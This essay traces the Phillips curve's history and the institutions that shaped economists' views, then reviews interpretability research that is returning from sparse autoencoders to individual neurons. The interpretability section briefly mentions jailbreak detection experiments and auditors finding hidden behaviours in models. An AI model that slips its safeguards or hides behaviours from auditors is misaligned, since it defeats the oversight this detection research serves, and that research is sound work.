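Economists and policymakers still disagree about how much the 2020 strategy delayed the response. Powell says that it complicated communication. Mark Gertler and Luca Gagliardone, whose work Bernanke and Blanchard describe, give it a larger role. They argue that a commitment to high employment during an oil shock explains much of the inflation. Central banks with other strategies also responded late, which suggests that the forecast they shared with the Federal Reserve mattered more than the wording of its strategy. Still, the Federal Reserve had built the assumptions of a flat Phillips curve and low inflation into that strategy a few months before both failed.

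### The curve at the end of 2026

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as Federal Reserve chair in May 2026, openly opposes the idea that low unemployment and rising pay cause inflation. The Mercatus Center quotes him urging the Federal Reserve to abandon this "dogma" and blaming government spending and money creation instead. Conversable Economist's *A Foretaste of Warsh as Chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026) reproduces his remarks to a 2025 conference, where he said "Inflation is a choice" and denied that pandemics cause it.

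This contradicts Bernanke and Blanchard less than it seems to, because a central bank largely determines inflation over several years, while shocks can move it a long way in a single year. But Warsh's slogan leaves out the dilemma that Gordon and Phelps described. The Federal Reserve could probably have held inflation near 2 percent in 2021, but only by causing a good deal of unemployment.

Warsh (2026) said in *In Our Time*, a speech that August, that wage growth had long been an unreliable guide to future inflation. MUFG's *2026 Jackson Hole Recap* (2026) describes him as rejecting the Phillips curve outright. Yet he also said that policy should keep total demand in line with supply, which is hard to do without some estimate of slack. William Blair's *Warsh Wants Us To Think More About the Supply Side* raises the question of what will replace the curve. Campbell (2026) reported in *'We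 have a task force for that'* that Warsh has set up five task forces, one of which is studying what drives inflation.

Critics on the left object instead to how the curve is used. *The Philips Curve Is a Tool for Waging Class War on Workers* (2026), Jacobin's interview with Silas Xuereb, argues that central banks use it to justify putting people out of work. Whether the curve suits employers has no bearing on whether it is true, but the objection does apply to a policy of creating unemployment when the inflation came from oil or car parts.

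Recent figures partly support the curve's critics. In July 2025 unemployment was 4.2 percent and inflation, by the Federal Reserve's preferred price index, was 2.6 percent. Warsh put them at 4.1 and 3.7 percent in his August 2026 speech. A one-point rise in inflation with almost no change in unemployment must come from supply shocks, expectations or a mistaken estimate of the natural rate. In 2025 Powell had already pointed to tariffs, and longer-term expectations still looked stable in August 2026.

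Inflation reached 3.8 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting* (2026), while the Federal Reserve's interest rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent. The Taylor rule from the previous section would set the rate at 6.7 percent if output were at its potential, though Warsh does not trust such rules. In late November, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening* that traders were betting on a rate increase at the December meeting.

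## Which institutions helped economists correct the error, and which hindered them?

Most American macroeconomists stopped believing in the long-run tradeoff within about ten years of Friedman's address, and the Federal Reserve brought inflation down a few years later. The timing depended partly on where economists could publish, who employed the dissenters and what the Federal Reserve let outsiders see. Participants left good records of what these institutions did, but their effect is harder to establish because we can't observe how the 1970s would have gone without them.

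### The Brookings panel

Gordon (2007) recalls in *A Tribute to George Perry and William Brainard* that in the 1960s refereed journals often rejected papers on current policy as ephemeral, while conference volumes took three years to appear. In 1970 Arthur Okun and George Perry started a panel at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, to get around both problems. Two foundations paid for it, according to Brookings (1970), and its journal, the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, came out about three months after each meeting.

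The panel met three times a year. At first each member was responsible for one topic, and Gordon's was wages and prices. Before every meeting he had to send in about 1,000 words on recent surprises, and once a year he had to write a full paper that a reader of the *Economic Report of the President* could follow. Two discussants criticised each paper, and the editors added their own objections. A week before the first meeting, Okun and Perry sent Gordon five paragraphs of instructions and three more on what he had left out.

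This made it hard to avoid answering for a bad forecast. Gordon put the expectations coefficient c at 0.45 at that first meeting, and by the end of the year he was explaining to the same people why inflation was higher than his equations had predicted. His later estimates appeared in the same journal, where anyone could compare them with the first. The panel also worked quickly on supply shocks. Blinder (2021), in *BPEA and Monetary Policy over Fifty Years*, points to a paper on crop failures and food prices that came months before the 1973 oil shock. Gordon's analysis of supply shocks appeared in early 1975, three years before Phelps published a similar one.

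The panel was less good at catching errors that its members shared. Perry and Solow, the discussants of Gordon's first paper, also had low estimates of c. Like Gordon, they used past inflation to stand in for expected inflation, so they had little reason to question that choice. Sargent did question it, but he published his objection elsewhere.

Blinder, who took part from 1972, writes that Okun and Perry also seemed to regard "stamping out the scourge of monetarism" as part of their mission. When he and a co-author wrote a paper on another subject, one of the editors insisted on a page about the money supply. Monetarists still got a hearing. Blinder counts 25 papers on money in the 1970s, six of them written or co-written by William Poole, the "house monetarist". Lucas and Sargent's school was mostly absent, and Gordon praises the editors for staying "entirely away" from it and leaving it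 to a rival series that began in 1973. So the panel was a good place to re-estimate c, but economists were unlikely to learn there that they might be misreading the estimates.

Insiders wrote both of these histories, which make the correction look faster than it was. Blinder says the conflict over whether the long-run curve was vertical was nearly over by 1972 or 1973. But in 1973 Gordon still called the evidence inconclusive, and Solow and Perry were still defending a tradeoff.

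### Friedman's workshop

According to Leeson, Friedman had his version of the natural rate argument by 1960, but it first appeared in writing in April 1966. For about six years, economists outside Friedman's circle had no text to check.

The best-documented effect of Friedman's Money and Banking Workshop at Chicago is that it helped change Gordon's mind. For most of his time at Chicago, Gordon also sat on the Brookings panel, where Friedman had few allies. Having to face both groups may be why he changed his mind sooner than Solow or Perry, though one person's history is weak evidence that a workshop is valuable.

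### Regional banks that could disagree

The Federal Reserve has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose presidents share five of the twelve votes on the policy committee. *Federal Reserve Structure and the Production of Monetary Policy Ideas* (Bordo and Prescott 2023) explains how a regional bank could hold an unpopular view for decades. Local member banks elect six of its nine directors, and the directors choose its president, subject to the Board's approval, so a new administration cannot simply replace the people in charge. In 1955 Chairman William McChesney Martin abolished the small executive committee that had made most decisions between meetings. All twelve presidents then needed opinions on monetary policy, and more of them hired economists.

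D. C. Johns, president of the St. Louis Fed, felt that Washington was ignoring him. In 1958 he hired Homer Jones, who had once taught Friedman, to run his research department. Economists there came to argue that the Federal Reserve could reduce inflation by controlling the money supply. Their best-known article, by Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan in 1968, reported that monetary policy affected the economy faster and more strongly than taxes and government spending did. The president of the Atlanta Fed held similar views in the 1950s and early 1960s, but they disappeared from the bank when he retired. In St. Louis these views outlasted several presidents because the research staff held them too.

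The regional banks' freedom to dissent depended partly on the chairman. Some governors wanted the whole system to express a single view, but Martin refused to silence Jones. Under Arthur Burns, the Board began reviewing the Reserve Banks' publications before release, a practice that lasted into the 1990s. Burns liked control, but he also had reason to fear that hostile members of Congress would use public disagreements against the Federal Reserve. The St. Louis bank's president and directors still backed their researchers.

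Economists at the Board did take notice. Of 55 papers in one staff series from 1965 to 1969, 14 dealt with monetarist questions, though some argued against monetarism. The policy committee remained unconvinced, and Bordo and Prescott concede that the St. Louis Fed had little effect on policy in the short run. They think its work influenced policy in 1979, when Paul Volcker began to target the money supply. But Blinder concludes from Volcker's memoir that Volcker used money targets mainly to commit the committee to fighting inflation and to explain the fight to the public. Prescott works at the Cleveland Fed, so he has some interest in finding regional banks useful. The St. Louis Fed clearly kept a minority view alive, but it is only plausible that this shortened the inflation.

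*Greater Than the Sum* (Clement, 2000) describes a group that John Kareken, a University of Minnesota professor, formed at the Minneapolis Fed in 1970 with Sargent, Neil Wallace and Thomas Muench. They set out to build a model of the economy that would show which policy rule was best. About a year later they received a draft by Robert Lucas. Wallace found it difficult, and says he gave it more attention than he might have because he and Lucas had been classmates. The draft contained the reasoning behind the Lucas critique, which meant that the group's model could not be used to compare policy rules. They scrapped the model in the spring of 1973.

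This is the clearest case in the episode of researchers dropping their own project because of an argument. The project was also easy to drop, since no policymaker yet depended on the model.

Two successive presidents of the Minneapolis Fed, Bruce MacLaury and Mark Willes, then took the new ideas to the policy committee. *Rational Expectations*, the bank's essay for general readers, said that monetary policy "cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates". Policy again hardly changed before Volcker, but by the 1980s a fifth to a quarter of the Board's working papers cited Lucas, Sargent or three others close to them. The dissenters were also overconfident. After a series of seminars in 1975, the bank's Preston Miller wrote that their model had "no serious rivals", but by 1982 the evidence had turned against its strongest claim, that predictable policy cannot affect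 output.

### The argument at Edgartown

In June 1978 the Boston Fed held a conference in Edgartown, Massachusetts, on why inflation and unemployment were both so high. The proceedings, *After the Phillips Curve* (1978), open with the bank's president, Frank Morris, admitting that he had lost the confidence in Keynesian models he had felt as a Treasury official under Kennedy. *Stagflation and the crossroad in macroeconomics* (Goutsmedt, 2017) describes the Boston Fed as one of the regional banks most reluctant to accept disinflation, so it deserves credit for inviting Lucas and Sargent. Journalists, a trade union economist and a representative of General Electric also attended.

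Lucas later said that being at the meeting was like being "in the enemy camp". He and Sargent told their hosts that the predictions of Keynesian models had been "wildly incorrect" and that minor repairs would be futile. Benjamin Friedman, the discussant, replied that some current Keynesian models already assumed that households and firms made the best choices they could, a feature Lucas and Sargent said was missing. He asked them to name the models they meant and examine how well those models had forecast. The volume prints his comments, their response and his rebuttal.

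Goutsmedt notes that Lucas and Sargent never explained stagflation in detail and did not mention oil. The Keynesians did have a detailed explanation. Lawrence Klein used a model linking many national economies to show that a jump in oil prices raises inflation and unemployment together. Poole objected that Klein had imposed the higher price. He said a proper experiment would cut the supply of oil and use the model to calculate the price.

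In *Summary and Evaluation*, Solow gave the standard models a B or B minus and said that every orthodoxy, including his own, "needs to have a kick in the pants frequently". He warned that economists can almost always patch up a model after the fact, so the real test was whether the patched models would survive the next unexpected event. Poole, who spoke after him, agreed that nobody yet had evidence that they would. From past forecasts, he estimated that the typical error a year ahead was about 1 percentage point for unemployment and 2 for inflation, only a little better than extrapolating each series from its own past.

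The conference came too late to do much to correct the original error. Many models already included the natural rate, and few participants changed sides. Solow still had trouble accepting the vertical long-run curve, partly because he knew nobody who believed that high unemployment would bring accelerating deflation. But the conference produced a written record of the next dispute, with both sides answering each other's objections.

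Four months later, Lucas's ideas got a much better reception at a more academic conference in Bald Peak, New Hampshire. Lucas remembered people lining up to tell him he was right. But Gordon dates the peak of Lucas's school to the morning of 13 October, just before two economists at the same conference presented a statistical test that three discussants criticised severely. Goutsmedt sees in the two meetings the start of a split between academic research and the models that policymakers use. Morris had complained at Edgartown that he would be about to retire by the time Lucas and Sargent delivered the usable system they were promising in ten years.

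### Public figures and secret forecasts

The government published new price and unemployment figures every month, and all sides used them. This probably did more than any conference to make the old model's failure hard to deny. But useful evidence accumulated slowly because, as Poole pointed out at Edgartown, most of the useful variation in the data comes from the business cycle. He noted that one paper there relied on only nine postwar peaks and nine troughs. Its evidence that inflation was responding more slowly came from the last two observations. He suggested studying other countries, since the only other way to get more data was to wait.

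In late 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, began a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. It recorded their forecasts of output, prices and unemployment, so forecasters who had missed the inflation could not easily claim later to have predicted it. It is plausible, but not documented, that the survey affected the dispute over c. The survey had only just begun when economists made the early estimates of c, most of which inferred expected inflation from past inflation.

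The Federal Reserve was much less open. Until the early 1990s the policy committee did not announce its decisions when it made them. It published a short summary soon after each meeting but, as Romer and Romer explain, held back the detailed minutes for five years. When someone requested the minutes in 1975 under the Freedom of Information Act, the Board fought a long legal battle to keep them closed.

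The staff's forecasts also stayed internal. Christina Romer finds that during the Great Inflation, their inflation forecasts for just two quarters ahead were too low by an average of 1.2 percentage points. She also estimates the natural rate of unemployment implied by the forecasts. Her estimates are rough because she has to assume that unemployment caused every predicted change in inflation.

| Period | Natural rate implied by staff forecasts (%) |
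|---|---|
| Martin, October 1967 to January 1970 | 2.5 |
| Burns, February 1970 to June 1975 | 3.1 |
| Burns, July 1975 to February 1978 | 8.2 |
| Miller, March 1978 to July 1979 | 4.6 |
| Volcker, August 1979 to July 1987 | 8.0 |

If the forecasts had been public in 1970, an outsider could have asked why the staff thought the natural rate was around 3 percent when the government's published figure was close to 4. But publishing them might not have helped much, because private forecasters were making similar mistakes.

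Romer suggests that the staff's optimism helps explain why Martin did not act on his own, sounder views, though this is an inference. Trust in the staff is a weaker explanation for the committee's mistakes under Burns, who had his own theory of inflation and questioned the staff's benchmark for unemployment.

The forecasts helped mislead the committee, but they later became some of the best evidence of what went wrong. Without them, historians would have to rely much more on recollections such as Burns's 1979 lecture.

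### Targets, models and textbooks

In 1962 President Kennedy's economists called 4 percent unemployment a "reasonable and prudent" goal. Raising a public unemployment goal is harder than correcting a private estimate, because it looks like giving up on the people who would remain unemployed. Solow made this point at Edgartown when he said that anyone who puts the natural rate at 5.5 percent needs a very good reason before facing the unemployed, and should be sure that it is not 3.5 or 4.5.

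In the Humphrey–Hawkins Act of 1978, Congress set a goal of 4 percent unemployment for 1983, though the Council of Economic Advisers was about to say that unemployment could not safely go much below 6 percent. The same law required the Federal Reserve to present targets for money growth and explain large misses, so it pushed policy toward both lower unemployment and monetary restraint. The unemployment goal probably slowed the revision of official estimates of the economy's potential, but it can't be the whole reason they were wrong, because Orphanides found that outside researchers with no target to defend produced similar estimates.

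Large models were less of an obstacle than one might expect. Board staff began building theirs in 1966 with Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, and by 1974, years before policy changed for good, it included the natural rate hypothesis. Rebuilding the model to allow for rational expectations took until the 1990s. In the meantime the staff worked on things they needed sooner, such as world trade and floating exchange rates. The delay may have done little harm, since the repaired Keynesian equations forecast the disinflation of the early 1980s fairly well.

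Textbooks were slow too. Goutsmedt and Rubin credit two 1978 textbooks with bringing the vertical long-run curve into the Keynesian tradition. Government economists had by then accepted it for eight years, so textbooks can hardly have held policy back, though students in those years may have learned the old curve. The change in graduate training also had a drawback. Laurence Meyer, who ran a forecasting firm, thanked Lucas for "a virtual monopoly", because for two decades hardly any new graduates learned to build the large models his clients wanted.

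### Britain and West Germany

Britain and West Germany had neither a Brookings panel nor an American-style network of dissenting regional banks. The figures below come from Geoffrey Moore's paper in the Boston Fed volume. He measured inflation from December to December and rounded to whole numbers, so the American rates differ from the yearly averages given earlier.

| Country | Unemployment 1973, 1975, 1977 (%) | Inflation 1973, 1975, 1977 (%) |
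|---|---|---|
| United States | 5, 8, 7 | 9, 7, 7 |
| Britain | 3, 5, 7 | 10, 25, 12 |
| West Germany | 1, 4, 4 | 8, 5, 4 |

The United States did better than Britain but worse than West Germany, which suggests that American institutions were not decisive. West Germany halved its inflation while unemployment rose from 1 to 4 percent. Its central bank was legally independent of the government, and from the end of 1974 it announced a yearly target for money growth. In 1976, three years before Volcker acted, the British prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that the old Keynesian approach was finished. His announcement was not enough, and Leeson notes that disinflation in Britain proved far more costly than its supporters had imagined.

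A comparison of three countries is weak evidence, especially when they also differed in wage bargaining and exchange rates. It is also better evidence about policy than about when economists changed their minds, because a central bank can bring inflation down without resolving an American argument about c.

In *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the U.S. Great Inflation*, Weise (2008) argues that political constraints, not mistaken beliefs, explain the Federal Reserve's behaviour. If he is right, faster journals and public minutes would have changed economists' minds sooner but had little effect on interest rates. West Germany fits this view fairly well, since politicians there had less control over the central bank. The view is a poor explanation of Burns's behaviour, because he already had doubts about tight money before he became chairman.

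## How are interpretability researchers handling doubts about a founding assumption?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he said he had misread evidence he had helped produce. Cammarata works on interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain what an AI model does from the numbers inside it. Around 2020 he and others had reported signs that neural networks mix unrelated concepts in their neurons. Much of the field came to assume that nobody could make sense of single neurons, and built tools to avoid relying on them. Those tools began to disappoint in 2025, and from late that year several groups returned to studying neurons and found them easier to understand than expected.

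### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes this list through a stack of layers. Every layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the list, its activation. The model multiplies the activation by a fixed set of numbers that belongs to that neuron, its output vector, and adds the result to the list:

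contribution = activation × output vector

A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collected the inputs on which it fired most strongly and looked for something they had in common. Often the inputs had nothing obvious in common. One famous neuron, in an image model, fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that fires on unrelated things polysemantic.

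The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could represent five concepts as directions 72 degrees apart on a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis. The two activations give a point on the graph, and the network checks for a concept by measuring how far that point lies along the concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, so the first concept is easy to identify. But if only the two neighbours are present, they read 0.19 each and the first concept reads 0.62, so the absent concept looks more present than the two that are there.

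So the scheme works only when few concepts occur at once. It also makes each neuron take part in nearly every concept, so anyone who looks at one neuron sees a jumble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic's researchers studied it in a tiny network that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

The evidence from real networks came from a few papers. *Zoom In* (Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, 2020) showed a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2023, two groups tried to measure how many neurons in language models people could understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and they concluded that the neuron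 is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The other group, at OpenAI, used one language model to explain the neurons of another, in a project Cammarata had started. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a model's internal activity, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a much longer menu:

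x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. If superposition is right, the features should be the concepts the model had combined, and researchers can study them instead of neurons. Early results looked promising, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars in funding followed.

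### Trouble with the replacement

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that sparse autoencoders only roughly approximate a language model's internal activity. When researchers replaced the activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the drop in performance on a scale that made it look small.

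In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful anyway. They reasoned that autoencoders should already beat simpler methods at something if they were going to help with hard safety problems later. They chose the task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some requests in the data used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Others contained harmful text but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in it. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

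The simple method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal numbers, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information the task needed. The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting.

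Other groups had similar trouble. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction accuracy, which developers had been working to improve, may be a poor guide to usefulness. The DeepMind team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested in them". In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described the team's wider shift that year from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure practical progress.

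Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's inference from the detector test. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe, Marks argued, so the test is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right concepts. A commenter added that a probe is fitted to the human definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept, and that interpretability researchers should want to find the model's version. These are good objections to the single experiment, but a member of the team replied that the change of priorities was based on several failed applications and on known flaws in the features, and that if autoencoders were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

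All of these results were compatible with superposition being real and autoencoders being a poor way to undo it. None of them showed that neurons were readable.

### Neurons as good as learned features

The first direct challenge came in November 2025 from Transluce, a research organisation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written at Transluce and Stanford University, compares the size of circuits made of neurons with the size of those made of autoencoder features. A circuit is a set of a model's internal parts that is enough to produce some behaviour. If concepts are spread thinly over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should be much larger than one made of well-chosen features.

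Their main test was grammar. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by influence on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. Then they kept only the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and checked 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons kept) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons kept)

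If the preference for the right verb is 4 points in the full model, 0 when every neuron is set to its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, knocking out only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to score close to perfectly on both tests, which is similar to the number of autoencoder features needed.

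Earlier researchers had found neurons far worse, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. First, previous comparisons had used the output of the whole block of neurons. The model computes that output by multiplying each activation by its output vector and adding the results, so every number in it blends thousands of neurons. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, earlier researchers had ranked parts by influence using the usual method, which is noisy in deep networks. A more accurate method closed the rest of the gap.

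The finding shows only how many neurons matter for a task, and the neurons in a small circuit could still be impossible to interpret. Grammar is also an easy case. But in a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

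### Cammarata's retraction

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the car-and-dog circuit and took it to mean that the network was storing a car signal in dog neurons for a later layer to read back out. When Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, reexamined the original evidence, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. The car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind they ever showed, and he knows of no other published example.

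He also found that architecture, rather than superposition, made InceptionV1, the image model that early researchers studied most, look so tangled. Those researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each one. This is the best evidence in the essay because he changed one thing at a time, though it comes from image models.

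For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He thinks much of what looks like a mixture of unrelated jobs is one job that grew during training. One neuron he followed first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

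Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. He also says that a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be connected on a closer look. For example, an automated tool listed unrelated jobs for a neuron that detects references to the *Titanic*, but many of these were places where "boat" was about to come next. However, if researchers re-examine mainly the neurons that look messy, the share of clean ones can only go up. A person can find some link between almost any two concepts afterwards, so watching neurons grow during training, as he did with "iy", is much better evidence than a link found in the finished model.

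### Two studies from November

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements to accompany the essay. Cammarata worked on both, so they are not independent. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier parts of the model make each neuron fire and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's firings by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

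Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, from which another model predicted each neuron's behaviour. The model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the predicted activations, they reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage, counting only strong firings. New text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

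The last of these results is the most convincing, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such text. The 95 percent test is fairly easy, since most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron. The 2.9 percent may be more significant than it sounds because, as Bushnaq complained about autoencoders, a small rise in loss can cancel a lot of training in a good model. The team also concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

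A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed two weeks later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" on questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

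Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had said, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

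The 1 percent figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90 percent, because the two measure different things. The "John" neuron has one output and two unrelated sets of inputs, so a researcher could say it has one job or two, depending on whether they look at its output or its inputs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also found that noise from some parts of the text corrupts the J-lens's readings, and they built an improved version.

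Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons identified harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A similar result led DeepMind to cut back on autoencoders. However, neurons need no extra training, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons could still be much more readable than researchers thought in 2023 without being the best tool for catching misuse.

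### Objections

On 28 November the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether Goodfire's first result holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, as in Goodfire's test. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no router.

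| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

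Goodfire's model kept only 7.8 percent of the neurons in its chosen experts, but that figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, it found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. Neurons in experts may also look specialised because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

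This is good evidence that the 92.2 percent figure does not carry over to dense models. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the title, because the study counts neurons and does not test whether anyone can read them. A larger model stores more information and could use more neurons on each token while each neuron stays readable. The measure may also exaggerate the rise, because larger models have lower loss, so the 2.9 percent threshold allows a smaller absolute increase in loss. Still, 286,000 neurons for a single token is far too many for a person to go through, so researchers will need automated tools even if every neuron is readable.

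Another objection concerns the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that matter for safety.

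Other researchers defend superposition in a different part of the model, the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the standard view that neurons are polysemantic. They wrote in August, before Cammarata's essay, but one of their arguments holds even if every neuron has one clear meaning. All the parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has concepts. Two parts that never work together can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing useful, so the connections between neurons may still mislead researchers.

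*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) accepts compression of this kind in the residual stream but rejects it in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the noise would probably take more resources than superposition saves, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's neuron layers into working parts and finds fewer parts than neurons. Her view would explain why Anthropic's researchers see superposition where Cammarata sees clean neurons, but most of her reasons are theoretical.

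In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) doubts an assumption both camps tend to make, that a direction in a model's activity stands for a concept. He trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he adds it. If ordinary neurons behave like this, a neuron's fixed output vector could mean different things at different activations, and neither the J-lens nor an autoencoder would reveal it. But Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so he has shown only that such vectors exist, not how common they are.

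### How it compares with the Phillips curve

Friedman and Phelps had never shared the assumption they attacked, and they made their theoretical case before the data contradicted it. In interpretability, some of the first doubts came from people who had invested in the old view. The DeepMind team had put a lot of work into autoencoders, and Cammarata had helped to write the 2020 paper and start the project that found 1.7 percent. He resembles Robert Gordon, who kept re-estimating his own equation. Gordon got dates and reasons wrong when he later described how he changed his mind, so there is reason to check Cammarata's account against the original papers. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in concluding that networks are easy to understand.

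Some of the old tests were built on the assumption they were meant to check, as were the early estimates of c. Researchers who already believed that neurons were unreadable compared autoencoder features with the blended output of the neurons, and the comparison favoured the features. This flaw doesn't explain the median score of 0 out of 14, because the 2023 raters looked at real neurons and could have found patterns. They may have missed patterns because they looked only at what makes neurons fire, or the small model they studied may have been messier than recent ones. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 model would help show which explanation is right.

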